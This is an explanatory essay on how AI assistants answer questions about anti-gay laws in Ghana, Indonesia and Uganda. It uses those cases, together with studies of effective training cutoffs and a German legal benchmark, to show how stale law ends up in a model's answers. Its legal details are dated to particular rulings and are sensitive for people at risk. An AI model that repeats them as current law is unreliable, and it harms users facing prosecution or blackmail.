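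In early June the Speaker, Alban Bagbin, directed members to reconsider the bill they had voted on in May, because they had not fully followed Parliament's rules. One rule requires at least one sitting day to pass before the third reading, the final vote, so that members can check that the text includes every amendment they have adopted. Some amendments did not fully appear in the committee's report, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). There were also mistakes in the fines. De Barros (2026), in *Ghana's Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill*, explained in November that Parliament would have to correct the errors, rescind the vote and hold it again.

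Politicians and journalists kept predicting when this would be finished:

- On 10 June an opinion article, The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Article 108* (2026), expected the bill to reach the president later that month.
- On 31 July the Speaker thought that the bill would probably return to the House that day, with only three clauses open to change, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). Parliament adjourned that day without touching it.
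- In August he called a special session for the end of the month. Stewart (2026), in *Ghana’s Parliament may make anti-LGBTQ bill harsher during special session*, thought members might use it to reopen the bill.
- In early November the Majority Leader, James Agalga, promised that the president would "absolutely" have it before the month was out, as De Barros reported.

Members were still arguing about prison terms on 1 December. GhanaMMA's *Anti-LGBTQ Bill* (2026) describes a debate at the second consideration stage, in which the opposition wanted three to five years for people "engaged in LGBT activities" and Samuel Nartey George, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to keep the proposed two to three. A model given any of the four predictions, and nothing later, might reasonably have inferred that the bill was law by Christmas.

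Under Ghana's rules, a second consideration has to come before the third reading. The House had therefore presumably cancelled its May vote by the time of this debate, although GhanaMMA's account does not mention a vote to do so. If the House had cancelled it, the bill had moved back a stage. "Parliament passed the bill in May 2026" would still be true, but it would no longer describe the bill's current status.

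Someone in Accra who asks an assistant about blackmail needs to know which rules bind him now. The bill Stewart describes would punish anyone who "holds out as" LGBTQ with three years in prison. It would also require people to report prohibited acts to the police or other authorities, with up to three years in prison for those who don't. Lawyers, journalists and health workers would be exempt when representing, reporting on or treating LGBTQ people.

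None of this was in force on 1 December. Section 104 punishes an act, so a man who tells a police officer that he is gay does not confess to an offence under it. Under the bill, saying so might itself be a crime. The bill's duty to report does not yet bind a friend he confides in. An assistant that treats the bill as law could frighten him away from a friend who would have gone to the station with him or found him a lawyer.

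The reverse error, treating an existing ban as not yet in force, is worse. Hessoun describes the bill as one that criminalises same-sex relations, and allAfrica's July article gives that as its purpose. George told Parliament that the bill had never really been about criminalising the people who engage in the acts, while asking for two to three years in prison for them. An assistant could correctly learn from such reports that the bill is not law, but wrongly conclude that sex between men is legal until the president signs it, although section 104 still criminalises it.

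Even the bill's effect on that older offence is uncertain. Stewart wrote in August that it would keep the current three-year penalty for same-sex intimacy. If the two-to-three-year term discussed in the December debate applies to the same acts, it would add a two-year minimum, whereas the 1960 Act sets only a maximum. An assistant should give him the current maximum and say that members have not settled the new one.

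If Parliament votes for the bill again, President Mahama can sign it or send it back with his objections. If he sends it back, Parliament can pass it again with a two-thirds majority. The Ghanaian Chronicle's article suggests he could object under Article 108 of the constitution, which reserves bills that cost public money to the president. Critics say this bill would cost money because the state would have to feed prisoners and run rehabilitation programmes. Its supporters answer that it relies on existing institutions. Once the president signs the bill, the Supreme Court can no longer dismiss a challenge as premature.

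### Indonesia: one country, two criminal laws

Ghana's section 104 applies throughout the country. In Indonesia, whether a law against gay sex applies depends on the province. The national criminal code has no offence of consensual sex between adults of the same sex. But Aceh, the province at the northern tip of Sumatra, has the power to make Islamic criminal law, and its 2014 criminal code, which took effect in October 2015, punishes sex between men and sex between women. The maximum penalty is 100 strokes of the cane, a fine in gold, or 100 months in prison. In May 2017, officials in Banda Aceh, the provincial capital, caned two young men 83 times each in front of a crowd after residents broke into a rented room and found them together.

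An assistant that answers "legal" for Indonesia is right about Jakarta, but its answer could get a man in Banda Aceh flogged. Answering "illegal" would be wrong for the great majority of Indonesians. A tracker that gives each country a single colour has to make one of these errors or add a note, which a model may drop when it reduces the page to a sentence. The assistant has to ask where the person is or give both answers. It should not assume that Aceh's code exempts visitors or people of other religions, because the code also covers non-Muslims for offences that national law does not contain.

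Parliament also passed a new national criminal code in December 2022. The president signed it in January 2023, but it did not take effect until 2 January 2026. Article 411 punishes sex outside marriage with up to a year in prison, but only if a spouse, parent or child complains. Same-sex couples cannot marry in Indonesia, and rights groups have warned that families could use the article against them. It is not clear that courts will read it that way.

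For three years, an assistant that described the code as Indonesia's current law would have been wrong, because the code had not yet taken effect. Now it has, and an assistant that still treats it as pending is out of date. The complaint rule also matters for blackmail. A man in Jakarta whose blackmailer threatens to send pictures to his parents might have a legal reason to fear the threat as well as a personal one, because his parents are among the few people who could start a case.

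### Giving the date and the stage

Sex between men has been illegal in Ghana since the country became a republic in 1960, but the one-word answer "illegal" leaves out whether a man there can safely say he is gay, whether his friend must report him, and how long he could spend in prison. In Trinidad and Tobago, the legal status changed in 2018, 2025 and 2026, so a one-word answer is of little use without a date.

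An assistant can give the date and the bill's stage in two sentences. Keeping the answer short helps because a frightened person may not read a paragraph on parliamentary procedure, and adding every possible complication can bury the warning he needs. An answer about Ghana could read, "As of 1 December 2026, sex between men is a crime in Ghana, punishable by up to three years in prison under a 1960 law. A bill that would also punish identifying as gay is before Parliament and is not in force."

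The answer has to give the as-of date, which is the day for which the evidence supports the claim, not the day the assistant writes it. Suppose a man in Kumasi asks in January 2027, and the newest report the assistant can find describes the debate of 1 December. If the assistant writes "as of January 2027", it claims to know about a month in which Parliament could have voted on the bill and the president could have signed it. If it gives the December date and explains that the bill still needed both steps, he or a lawyer can check on them before he goes to the police.

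## Uganda's 2023 Act as a test of accuracy

Sex between men was a crime in Uganda long before 2023 and still is, so a model of almost any age will get that right. The duty to report it is harder to get right because it lasted only ten months. From 30 May 2023 until a court struck the duty down on 3 April 2024, Ugandan law required people who knew or reasonably suspected that someone had committed a homosexual offence to tell the police. If the man with the blackmailer lives in Kampala, he may want to know whether his doctor, landlord or lawyer has to report him, and an assistant could easily give him the answer from the wrong period.

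### What the Act punishes

The president signed the Anti-Homosexuality Act on 26 May 2023, and it took effect four days later. Parliament of Uganda's *The Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023* (2023) defines the offence of homosexuality as performing a sexual act on someone of the same sex, or allowing one. A "sexual act" means stimulation or penetration, "however slight", and the definition covers women as well as men. Consent is not a defence, and the maximum penalty is life imprisonment, which the Act defines as the rest of a person's natural life without the possibility of release.

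"Aggravated homosexuality" carries the death penalty. Some of the aggravating circumstances describe abuse, such as sex with a child, with an unconscious person or by force. But the charge can also apply to consenting adults if the partner is a relative, has a disability or is 75 or older, or if the accused has a previous conviction for homosexuality.

| Section | Offence | Maximum for an individual | Since April 2024 |
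|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sexual act with a person of the same sex | Life (10 years for an attempt) | In force |
| 3 | Aggravated homosexuality | Death (14 years for an attempt) | In force, except where the ground is a terminal illness |
| 9 | Knowingly allowing the use of premises for homosexuality | 7 years | Struck down |
| 10 | Entering, conducting or knowingly attending a same-sex marriage | 10 years | In force |
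| 11 | Promoting homosexuality | 20 years | In force, except the clause on letting property |
| 14 | Failing to report an offence against a child or vulnerable person | 5 years, or a fine of 100 million shillings | Struck down, with the rest of the section |
| 15 | Making a false or misleading accusation under the Act | 1 year | In force |

"Promotion" includes encouraging someone to commit an offence under the Act, publishing material that encourages homosexuality, funding activities that encourage it, and running an organisation that promotes or "normalises" it. A court can fine an organisation up to a billion shillings or cancel its licence. On its face, the clause on organisations applies to whoever operates one, so a man who asks such a group for help doesn't break it, whereas in Niger taking part is itself an offence.

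Being gay is not an offence under the Act either. Sections 2 and 3 both state that a person merely suspected of being homosexual, who has not committed a sexual act, is not guilty. President Yoweri Museveni asked for this when he sent the bill back to Parliament, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Report on the Anti Homosexuality Bill 2023* (2023). He also objected to the duty to report, but Parliament kept one.

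The duty to report was narrower than most descriptions of it. Section 14 required anyone who knew of or reasonably suspected an offence under the Act to tell the police, but it set a penalty only for failing to report offences against a child or a "vulnerable person". It did not apply to advocates, the lawyers licensed to practise in Uganda, so they never had to report a client under this section. A doctor who did not report two consenting adults broke the rule but faced no stated penalty. The doctor could hardly have relied on that, though, because the Act counts as vulnerable anyone who needs special protection because of illness or "social or personal status", along with refugees and people who cannot read.

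### What was already a crime

Uganda's colonial-era Penal Code already punished "carnal knowledge against the order of nature" with life imprisonment, and the Act did not repeal that offence. Parliament of Uganda's *The Anti-Homosexuality Bill 2023* (2023) criticises the code for dealing only with "unnatural offences", under section 145, and for having no penalty for promoting homosexuality.

The Act added new offences, named a wider range of sexual acts, and introduced the death penalty. A man accused of having anal sex with another man faced a maximum of life imprisonment under the basic offence both before and after the Act.

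Because the 2023 Act and the Penal Code overlap, ending the Act would not make gay sex legal. Mubangizi, in *Uganda’s unrelenting legislative efforts to criminalise same-sex relations*, traces an earlier Anti-Homosexuality Act to a 2009 bill. The Constitutional Court annulled that Act in August 2014 because too few members of Parliament had been present for the vote, but the Penal Code offence remained in force. An assistant that had learned only that "Uganda's anti-gay law" had fallen would have given users false reassurance. The same could happen if the Supreme Court annuls the 2023 Act, which is presumably why Human Rights Watch (2025) asked Parliament to repeal both the Act and the Penal Code provisions.

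### What the Constitutional Court struck down

Twenty-two petitioners, including activists, academics and a bishop, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the whole Act. On 3 April 2024 five judges unanimously refused. Their judgment, the Constitutional Court of Uganda's *Consolidated Constitutional Petitions No. 14, 15, 16 & 85 of 2023* (2024), struck down only sections 3(2)(c), 9, 11(2)(d) and 14. The judges struck down the duty to report, in section 14, because they held that the section "in its entirety" infringed the rights to health, privacy and freedom of religion.

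In assessing section 14, the judges first noted that patients who fear their doctors will report them to the police may avoid treatment, and that a 2019 national charter already promised patients confidentiality. They then considered a petitioner who hears confessions from gay Catholics and would have had to report them. They added that a wife might have to report her bisexual husband, or a parent their gay child. They also objected to the low threshold for reporting, writing that "reasonable suspicion" was "neither just nor pragmatic" in a society with a marked aversion to homosexuality.

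The simple answer is that nobody has to report, but a prosecutor could try to argue otherwise from one remark in the judgment. The judges called section 14 superfluous because the constitution already requires citizens to cooperate with lawful agencies in maintaining law and order. It would be odd to read that remark as restoring compulsory reporting, since the judges had just explained in the same passage why compulsory reporting harms patients, worshippers and families.

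The judges struck down the two provisions on property for a different reason. Section 9 and section 11(2)(d) punished owners who knowingly let premises for homosexuality or for activities that encouraged it. The judges found that this would deny gay people housing altogether, which they considered unjustifiable. A landlord therefore no longer risks seven years in prison under section 9 for renting a room to a gay couple. He may still object to them, since the judges mentioned with approval a general rule against tenants using premises for an unlawful purpose.

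Section 3(2)(c) had allowed the death penalty where the other person contracted a terminal illness, which the Act defines as a disease without a scientific cure, including HIV. The section applied even if the accused had not meant to transmit the illness, and the judges saw no justification in criminal law for punishing unintentional transmission this way. A separate 2015 law still punishes deliberate transmission.

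The court rejected the petitioners' entire challenge to the main offences, which argued that punishing consensual sex violated equality, dignity and privacy. The judges answered that Uganda's constitution bars same-sex marriage and does not list sexual orientation as a protected ground, and that the Act reflected the country's social values. The Judiciary of Uganda's *Constitutional Court pronounces itself on the Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2023 of Uganda* (2024) reports that they also considered the United States Supreme Court's 2022 abortion decision, *Dobbs*, for its reliance on national history and tradition.

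The petitioners took the case to the Supreme Court as Constitutional Appeal No. 7 of 2024. The appeal was still waiting for a hearing in September 2025, according to *Hon. Fox Odoi-Oywelowo & 21 Others v Attorney General & 3 Others*, a case summary by the rights organisation Chapter Four Uganda. There seem to be no news reports of a hearing since. The appeal challenges only the parts of the judgment that the petitioners lost, so it does not ask the Supreme Court to bring back the duty to report.

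### Three models and one question

Suppose the man asks three assistants, all without web search, whether his doctor, landlord or lawyer must report him to the police. Their knowledge stops in mid-2022, December 2023 and December 2024. The answers described below are inferred from those dates and from what people were publishing at the time, not from a test. The correct answer for all three professions is now no, at least under the Act.

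| Knowledge stops in | Doctor | Landlord | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | No: correct | No: correct | No: correct |
| December 2023 | Yes: false warning | Yes, and letting him a room may be a crime: false warning | Probably yes: wrong even in 2023 |
| December 2024 | No, if the model absorbed the details of the ruling | The same | No, if it absorbed the ruling or the exemption |

The oldest model gives the right answer only because its training data doesn't include the 2023 Act, so it has no record that the duty was introduced and later removed. It would also miss the death penalty and the 20-year sentence for promotion. If the man then asked whether he could safely set up a support group, the model might wrongly tell him that he could.

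A model could mistake a proposal from 2009 for part of Uganda's 2014 Anti-Homosexuality Act, which a court has since annulled. The 2009 bill would have given people "in authority" 24 hours to report an offence, with up to three years in prison if they failed. A May 2023 copy of Wikipedia's *LGBT rights in Uganda* described that proposal under the heading "2014 Anti-Homosexuality Act".

The December 2023 model has the opposite problem, because it learned about the Act when the duty to report was in force and widely discussed. *Lives at Risk* (2023), a September report on violence against LGBTI Ugandans, describes the law as making everyone "a mandated reporter of anyone suspected of homosexuality". A model trained on many such sentences would probably miss the exemption for advocates, which is one line near the end of the Act. It might then warn the man against speaking to a lawyer, the only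 professional whom section 14 had never required to report him.

By December 2024 the ruling was eight months old, and a model could have seen hundreds of articles about it. But most of the Act had survived, and headline writers led with that. *Constitutional Court endorses Uganda's anti-homosexuality law* (2024), an article in the Ugandan newspaper Bukedde, lists the four provisions the court struck down. Just above the list, it states that gay sex while HIV-positive can bring the death penalty, although the terminal-illness clause was one of the four. A model that had learned "the Act requires everyone to report" and then learned "the court upheld the Act" would wrongly conclude that everyone must still report.

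A developer who tested these models only on the duty to report might therefore rank the oldest first. To find out which model has accurate knowledge of Ugandan law, the developer would also have to ask about promotion, the death penalty and the 2024 ruling.

Later texts also repeat the old law, so a more recent cutoff doesn't guarantee a better answer. A passage in Chapter Four Uganda's *Simplified Guide on the Anti Homosexuality Act 2023* (2025) states that the Act requires citizens to report suspected violations or face punishment. The figures in that passage stop at August 2023, so its text may be older than the guide's date. The official Gazette text of the Act was published the year before the judgment, so it carries no warning about it. By contrast, the United Nations refugee agency's archived copy of Parliament of Uganda's *The Anti-Homosexuality Act, 2014* (2014) has a comment above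 it explaining that the court annulled that law.

The false warning could do real damage. A man beaten by blackmailers might avoid a clinic because he believes the doctor must report him, which is close to what the judges feared. But an assistant shouldn't promise him that nobody will report him. The ruling removed the duty to report, but a hostile landlord can still choose to go to the police. A doctor has less freedom to do so, because of patient confidentiality and because the ruling also removed a clause that protected professionals who broke confidentiality to report.

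### Two prosecutions that collapsed

In August 2023, police in Soroti, in eastern Uganda, detained a young man, and prosecutors accused him of "unlawful sexual intercourse" with a 41-year-old man. He was the first person in the country charged with aggravated homosexuality, according to Reuters' *Case against Ugandan man charged with “aggravated homosexuality” dropped, lawyer says* (2026). He spent 350 days in custody. On 2 February 2026, a magistrate dismissed the case after finding him mentally unfit for trial. His lawyers argued that the detention had caused him to develop psychosis and schizophrenia, as Agence France-Presse reported in The Citizen's *Uganda court dismisses first case under harsh anti-gay law*.

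Those headlines could mislead readers about which law he was charged under at the end. Prosecutors had replaced the capital charge in January 2024 with the Penal Code offence of carnal knowledge against the order of nature, so for his last two years as a defendant he faced life imprisonment under the older law. The magistrate based the decision on the defendant's state of mind, so it gives no guidance on how courts will apply the 2023 Act to anyone else.

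Reuters also listed gay sex that transmits a terminal illness among the aggravated offences, 22 months after the Constitutional Court struck down that provision. A model trained on such reports can repeat the error.

The second case began in February 2026 in Arua, in the north-west, where neighbours photographed two women of about 20 and complained to the police. The women faced prosecution for kissing in public, and a police spokeswoman said officers suspected them of group sex. On 17 July prosecutors confirmed that they had withdrawn the case, according to the Thai news site MGR Online's *อัยการยูกันดาสั่งไม่ฟ้องผู้หญิง 2 คนที่ถูกจับฐาน 'จูบกัน' ในที่สาธารณะ*. *Ugandan authorities drop case against two women accused of kissing in public* (La Jiwe, 2026) called the withdrawal a rare legal victory.

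The activist Frank Mugisha said afterwards that kissing is not an offence. This is consistent with the Act, whose definition of a sexual act does not include a kiss on the mouth. The case still took about five months to end. An assistant that correctly told the women that a kiss was not a crime under the Act would not have prepared them for an arrest.

Neither case ended in a conviction. Two cases are too few to show how often police use the Act, and a count of convictions would miss people whom police arrest and later release, as well as anyone who pays a blackmailer to avoid arrest. Rights groups told Agence France-Presse that people often use the law to threaten and extort LGBT Ugandans, so the blackmailer in Kampala can use the Act as a threat without going to court.

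In theory, the Act also gives a blackmailer's victim some leverage. Section 15 punishes misleading accusations and counts malicious ones as misleading, so it might cover a blackmailer who carries out his threat to report someone. This is only a reading of the text, and relying on it would be a serious risk for the victim, because the same investigation could examine whether the accusation was true.

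### Laws that protect victims change too

An assistant helping the man also has to know which offences the blackmailer may have committed. Two 2026 rulings that did not concern homosexuality changed that part of Ugandan law.

The first, in March, struck down the Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act of 2022, which had made it an offence to share someone's personal information without authorisation. That could have applied to a blackmailer who posted photographs online. The court found that Parliament had not followed the constitution when it passed the law, and one of the petitioners expected pending cases to collapse, according to Pulse Uganda's *Constitutional Court overturns Computer Misuse Act*. Despite the headline, the court struck down only the amendments, not the original Act of 2011. Of the three models, the two newer ones would probably still tell the man that he could complain under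 the 2022 law. The oldest would not, because its cutoff came before Parliament passed that law in September 2022.

The second ruling concerned sexual assault. Section 115 of the Penal Code punished indecent assault on "any woman or girl" with up to 14 years in prison, and insulting a woman's modesty, or intruding on her privacy in order to do so, with up to one year. It did not protect men, so police had to use other offences when a man reported an assault. In December 2025, a 21-year-old Kampala barber told police that a customer had locked him in a bedroom and forced a sexual act on him. Police charged the customer, who denies it, with homosexuality, according to The Independent's *'Bishop' Turyasingura committed to High Court for sodomizing barber*.

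The authorities treated the barber as a victim and withheld his name. But homosexuality is an awkward charge for an assault, because the offence applies regardless of consent and the Act also punishes a person who "allows" the sexual act. If officers doubted that the customer had used force, they could in principle treat the barber as a second offender. A charge of indecent assault doesn't carry that risk in the same way.

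On 4 November 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled that section 115 discriminated against men. Press accounts differ on what happened to the section. Pulse Uganda's *Constitutional Court overturns law criminalising insults against women* (2026) reported that the court had declared it unconstitutional, and referred to the offence in the past tense. The Observer's *Court extends indecent assault protection to men, bars magistrates from trying cases* (2026) reported that the five judges had ordered "any person" to replace "any woman or girl" in subsections (1) and (3), with immediate effect. A week later, Ssuubi's *Men win equal protection as courts rule on murder, defilement and corruption* (2026), in the same newspaper, also presented the ruling as a gain for men.

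If the court voided the section, nobody in Uganda, including women, can rely on it until Parliament acts. If it reworded the section, men gained protection that day and women kept theirs. The Observer's account is more likely to be right, because it gives the replacement words, the subsections and the date of effect. The two accounts could also describe the same order, since a court may find a provision unconstitutional and fix it by changing the wording. Both outlets reported that the Attorney General has twelve months to introduce amendments. Only the text of the judgment can settle whether the court voided or reworded the section, and a lawyer should check it before anyone relies on the section in court.

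According to The Observer, if blackmailers ambush and grope a man in Kampala, he can now report an indecent assault. The new wording took effect on 4 November, so it probably doesn't help a man assaulted this way in October. It also doesn't protect either man from the Anti-Homosexuality Act if the police ask why he was meeting another man.

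## Outdated law in a model's memory

An assistant with a December 2023 cutoff would probably tell a man in Kampala that his doctor must report him to the police. The answer is wrong today, but it is stale knowledge rather than an invention, because Ugandan law contained that duty for ten months.

Making up legal details, which researchers usually call hallucination, is a different error from repeating outdated law. Burkina Faso had never punished sex between men before 2025, so a model that described a colonial-era ban there would be describing a law that never existed. One answer can contain both errors, for instance if it presents a repealed offence as current and gives a prison term that no statute ever set.

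Outdated answers are harder to catch than invented ones. When a model makes up a section number, the number often changes if the user asks again, and a search for it finds nothing. An outdated answer tends to stay the same, and a search may well turn up an official page containing the same outdated information, which was correct when the page was written. Asking a second assistant doesn't help much if both models were trained on the same old pages.

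A model can also apply the wrong version of a law even when it has learned the right one, as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found with Chinese cases. This is a separate problem with different remedies.

### How old text outweighs new text

A model cannot have learned of a legal change made after its training cutoff, but it can also miss one made before it. Suppose the training data contain 100 sentences on whether sex between men is legal in Mali. Ninety-five call it legal because they predate the ban of December 2024, and five report the ban. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each correct next word. If nothing else in the sentences distinguishes the two groups, that average is lowest when the model gives "legal" a probability of 95 per cent. An assistant that always picks the most likely word would then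 answer "legal" every time, despite the five accurate reports.

These numbers are made up, and real training is more complicated. Models also learn from nearby words, such as a year, and developers can give some sources extra weight. But the example shows why a few weeks of news may not outweigh decades of older text.

Court decisions are another source of outdated law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 51 per cent cite law that parliament has since amended or repealed. For the Supreme Court the figure is 67 per cent. Some of those amendments changed only the wording. Still, a model trained on such decisions would be trained on examples of judges correctly applying the old section, and nothing in a decision from 2014 would show that the section changed in 2015.

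### The effective cutoff

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. This date may be much earlier than the cutoff the model's developer states.

To find each model's effective cutoff, the researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each word or word fragment, so a lower figure means the model predicts the text better. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

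The training data for RedPajama, an openly documented model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from around the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the public training data for the reason, and over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text they found came from versions older than 2023.

They identified two causes. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a collection from 2023 still holds years-old versions of many pages. Developers also run filters to remove duplicates, but these miss copies that differ by a few characters. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles got in from other websites. The model trained only on RefinedWeb had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, although the dataset's web pages ran to February 2023.

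Developers can correct for this. Models trained on the Pile, an older collection, closely matched their stated Wikipedia date, partly because the Pile's makers had included the March 2020 copy three times. When researchers trained a model on a version without the repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the danger with someone who seeks tax advice from a model advertised as current to 2023, but whose knowledge of the tax code effectively dates from 2022. Pages on gay rights probably present the same problem. If travel sites and blogs copied an article on Saint Lucia before the 2025 ruling, the copies may still describe the ban long after editors have corrected the original. Nobody seems to have measured this for such pages, so this is an inference.

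The models in that study are now old, and most developers keep their training data secret. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tested models in 2025 by asking each one 1,713 questions about news events since 2021. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 and looked for the date at which the scores suddenly dropped.

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, that date was September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff of July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's larger drop, in December 2024, fits its stated cutoff of January 2025, but a smaller drop in February 2023 meant that it knew the last two years less well than the period before. xAI's Grok-4 stayed accurate until its stated cutoff of November 2024, so the lag is common but not inevitable.

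The models also differed in how they handled questions about events after their knowledge cutoffs. After its last drop in accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 per cent of the questions, whereas gpt-oss-120b declined only 32 per cent and got most of the rest wrong. Asking the models for their own cutoffs was also unreliable, since gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 and Grok-4 gave a date a year too early.

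Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, separately from the end of its training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic says elsewhere that it trained the model on data up to July. Trinidad and Tobago's Court of Appeal restored the ban on gay sex between those dates, in March 2025. Haiku 4.5 may therefore have been trained on reports of the ruling and still have told a man in Port of Spain that gay sex was legal, which was untrue until the ban was lifted again in November 2026.

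*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) reports that training data is thin for the last months before a cutoff because other people have not yet had time to cite, index and republish what appeared then. Anthropic's dates for Fable 5.1, both June 2026, therefore look optimistic. Its four newest models appear to share that date. News of Niger's ban broke that month, so developers should test these models on the ban before assuming they cover it.

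### Small countries and small languages

A training set can't cover a change in the law that nobody has reported. The world's press overlooked Niger's ban for weeks, and the end of Niue's ban for months. Even when a change in a small country makes the news, far fewer people write about it afterwards than about a change in Britain or the United States.

Tests of how current a model is can miss this gap. Pęzik and colleagues took all their questions from eleven British and American news outlets, so a model could score well without containing any information about the past year's events in Ouagadougou. They plan versions for other countries, starting with Poland.

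Language also affects accuracy. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) report that half the world's websites are in English, and that only 38 of more than 7,000 languages each account for over 0.1 per cent of web content. They gave GPT-4o 94 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and told it to answer as a citizen of a given country, using the local language for each of 21 pairs of country and language. They counted an answer as an error if it missed the real average by half or more. The error rate was over five times higher for the languages with the least text online than for those with the most.

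That study is from 2024, and it measured opinions, which are a poor substitute for statutes. Its sample included Hausa, which is widely spoken in Niger. But Niger published its penal code in French, and Saint Lucia's laws are in English, so the shortage is probably more of pages about these countries than of pages in the languages of their laws. A man in Niamey who asks in Hausa may be affected by a shortage of pages in Hausa as well as a shortage of pages about Niger.

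### A test on German law

The most direct measurement of outdated legal knowledge in models comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions and answers based on dated versions of six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed them all and kept 312. They rejected questions for which the old and new law led to the same result, because the answers would not show which version a model had used.

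Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024. The training data of the two models tested on them, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, ends before then. In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025 and the tenant objects by email. The objection would previously have failed because the law required a signed letter, but from 1 January 2025 an email was enough.

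Each model answered in four settings:

- From memory alone, with no documents.
- With web search, where the model itself decided whether to search and what for.
- With retrieval by similarity. Software read the date of the events from the question and removed every version of the law not valid then. The model named the relevant statute, and the software fetched the sections closest in meaning to the question.
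- With retrieval by table of contents. The date filter was the same, but the model chose the sections from the statute's list of headings.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether the outcome was right, whether the reasoning was right, whether the answer cited the right provisions, and whether it used the right version of them. To check these grades, a legal expert separately graded 192 answers. Agreement was good overall, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.75. It was highest on outcomes (0.86) and lowest on the provisions cited (0.55).

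The table gives the share of the 115 questions on which each model got full marks, and how many it declined to answer.

| Model | Setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Provisions | Version | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Memory alone | 40% | 0% | 3% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Retrieval by similarity | 83% | 50% | 47% | 75% | 1 |
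| ChatGPT-5.1 | Retrieval by contents | 83% | 46% | 48% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Memory alone | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 17% | 19% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Retrieval by similarity | 87% | 51% | 50% | 70% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Retrieval by contents | 83% | 50% | 48% | 71% | 2 |

#### Why 40 per cent is worse than it looks

Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes (the tenant's objection is valid or it isn't), so random guessing would get about half of those right. ChatGPT-5.1 got 46 of the 115 outcomes right from memory but used the fully correct version of the law in only 16 answers. At least 30 of its right outcomes therefore came with a wrong or only partly correct version, and none came with fully correct reasoning. A user who sees only the conclusion cannot tell these answers from ones based on the current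 law.

The reviewers kept only questions on which the old law gives a different result, so a model that remembered the old law perfectly and always applied it would score close to zero. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows little law. Claude Sonnet 3.7's 24 per cent may partly reflect how accurately it remembered the old law and how consistently it applied it.

The zeros for reasoning mean only that no answer earned full marks. Even when given the right text, the two models earned full marks for reasoning on only about half the questions.

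#### Declining to answer

Prior and colleagues told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and to reply with a set sentence if the information was insufficient. They provided no texts in the memory-only setting, so a model following the instruction strictly would have replied with that sentence all 115 times. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

ChatGPT-5.1 had 46 right outcomes and 69 that were wrong or only partly right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 28 right, 65 wrong or partly right, and 22 refusals. The two models misled the user almost equally often, although ChatGPT-5.1 had far more right outcomes. For a man deciding whether to walk into a police station, "I don't have enough information" is a much safer reply than a confident answer based on outdated law, if he has somewhere else to ask.

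#### Why web search fell short

With web search, ChatGPT-5.1 got only eight more outcomes right than from memory alone. Search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 much more, but that model still missed over a third of the outcomes.

Prior and colleagues attribute the weakness of web search mainly to its preference for recent pages. That is a good explanation for questions about the past, where search did clearly better on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, but it can't explain the failures on these 115 questions, because the newest text was the right one. More likely, the models did not always search, or they found pages that had not been updated to reflect the amendment. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report how often each model searched. ChatGPT-5.1 used the right version in 17 per cent of its answers with search, barely more than the 14 per cent without it.

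Retrieval restricted by date did far better, and the two ways of choosing sections performed about equally well. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some questions, accuracy fell substantially.

#### When the older law governs

The other 197 questions pose the reverse problem, because the events took place while an earlier version of the law was in force. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, five months before an amendment allowed this. An assistant faces the same task if a blackmailer's photographs were taken before a ban.

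Prior and colleagues gave these questions to three newer models. On the 113 questions that depend on a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome in 50 per cent from memory and 73 per cent with either kind of dated retrieval. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 35 per cent to about 80, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 37 to between 44 and 50. ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search than from memory. The 84 questions that combine several provisions were somewhat harder for all three models.

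### From German tenants to a man in Niamey

The German figures come from 115 questions, all about rules that had changed, so they are not error rates for legal questions in general. Most countries have not changed the legal status of same-sex relations in recent years. The figures suggest what happens to people in the few that have.

The danger may be greater for them than in the German test. A tenant who writes that he got his notice in February 2025 has given the model a date, and if it is later than the training data, it is a clue that the law may have changed. The man with the blackmailer gives no date. His question about legality also has a yes-or-no answer, but an outdated model won't choose between yes and no at random. It will give nearly everyone who asks from Niger the answer that same-sex relations are legal.

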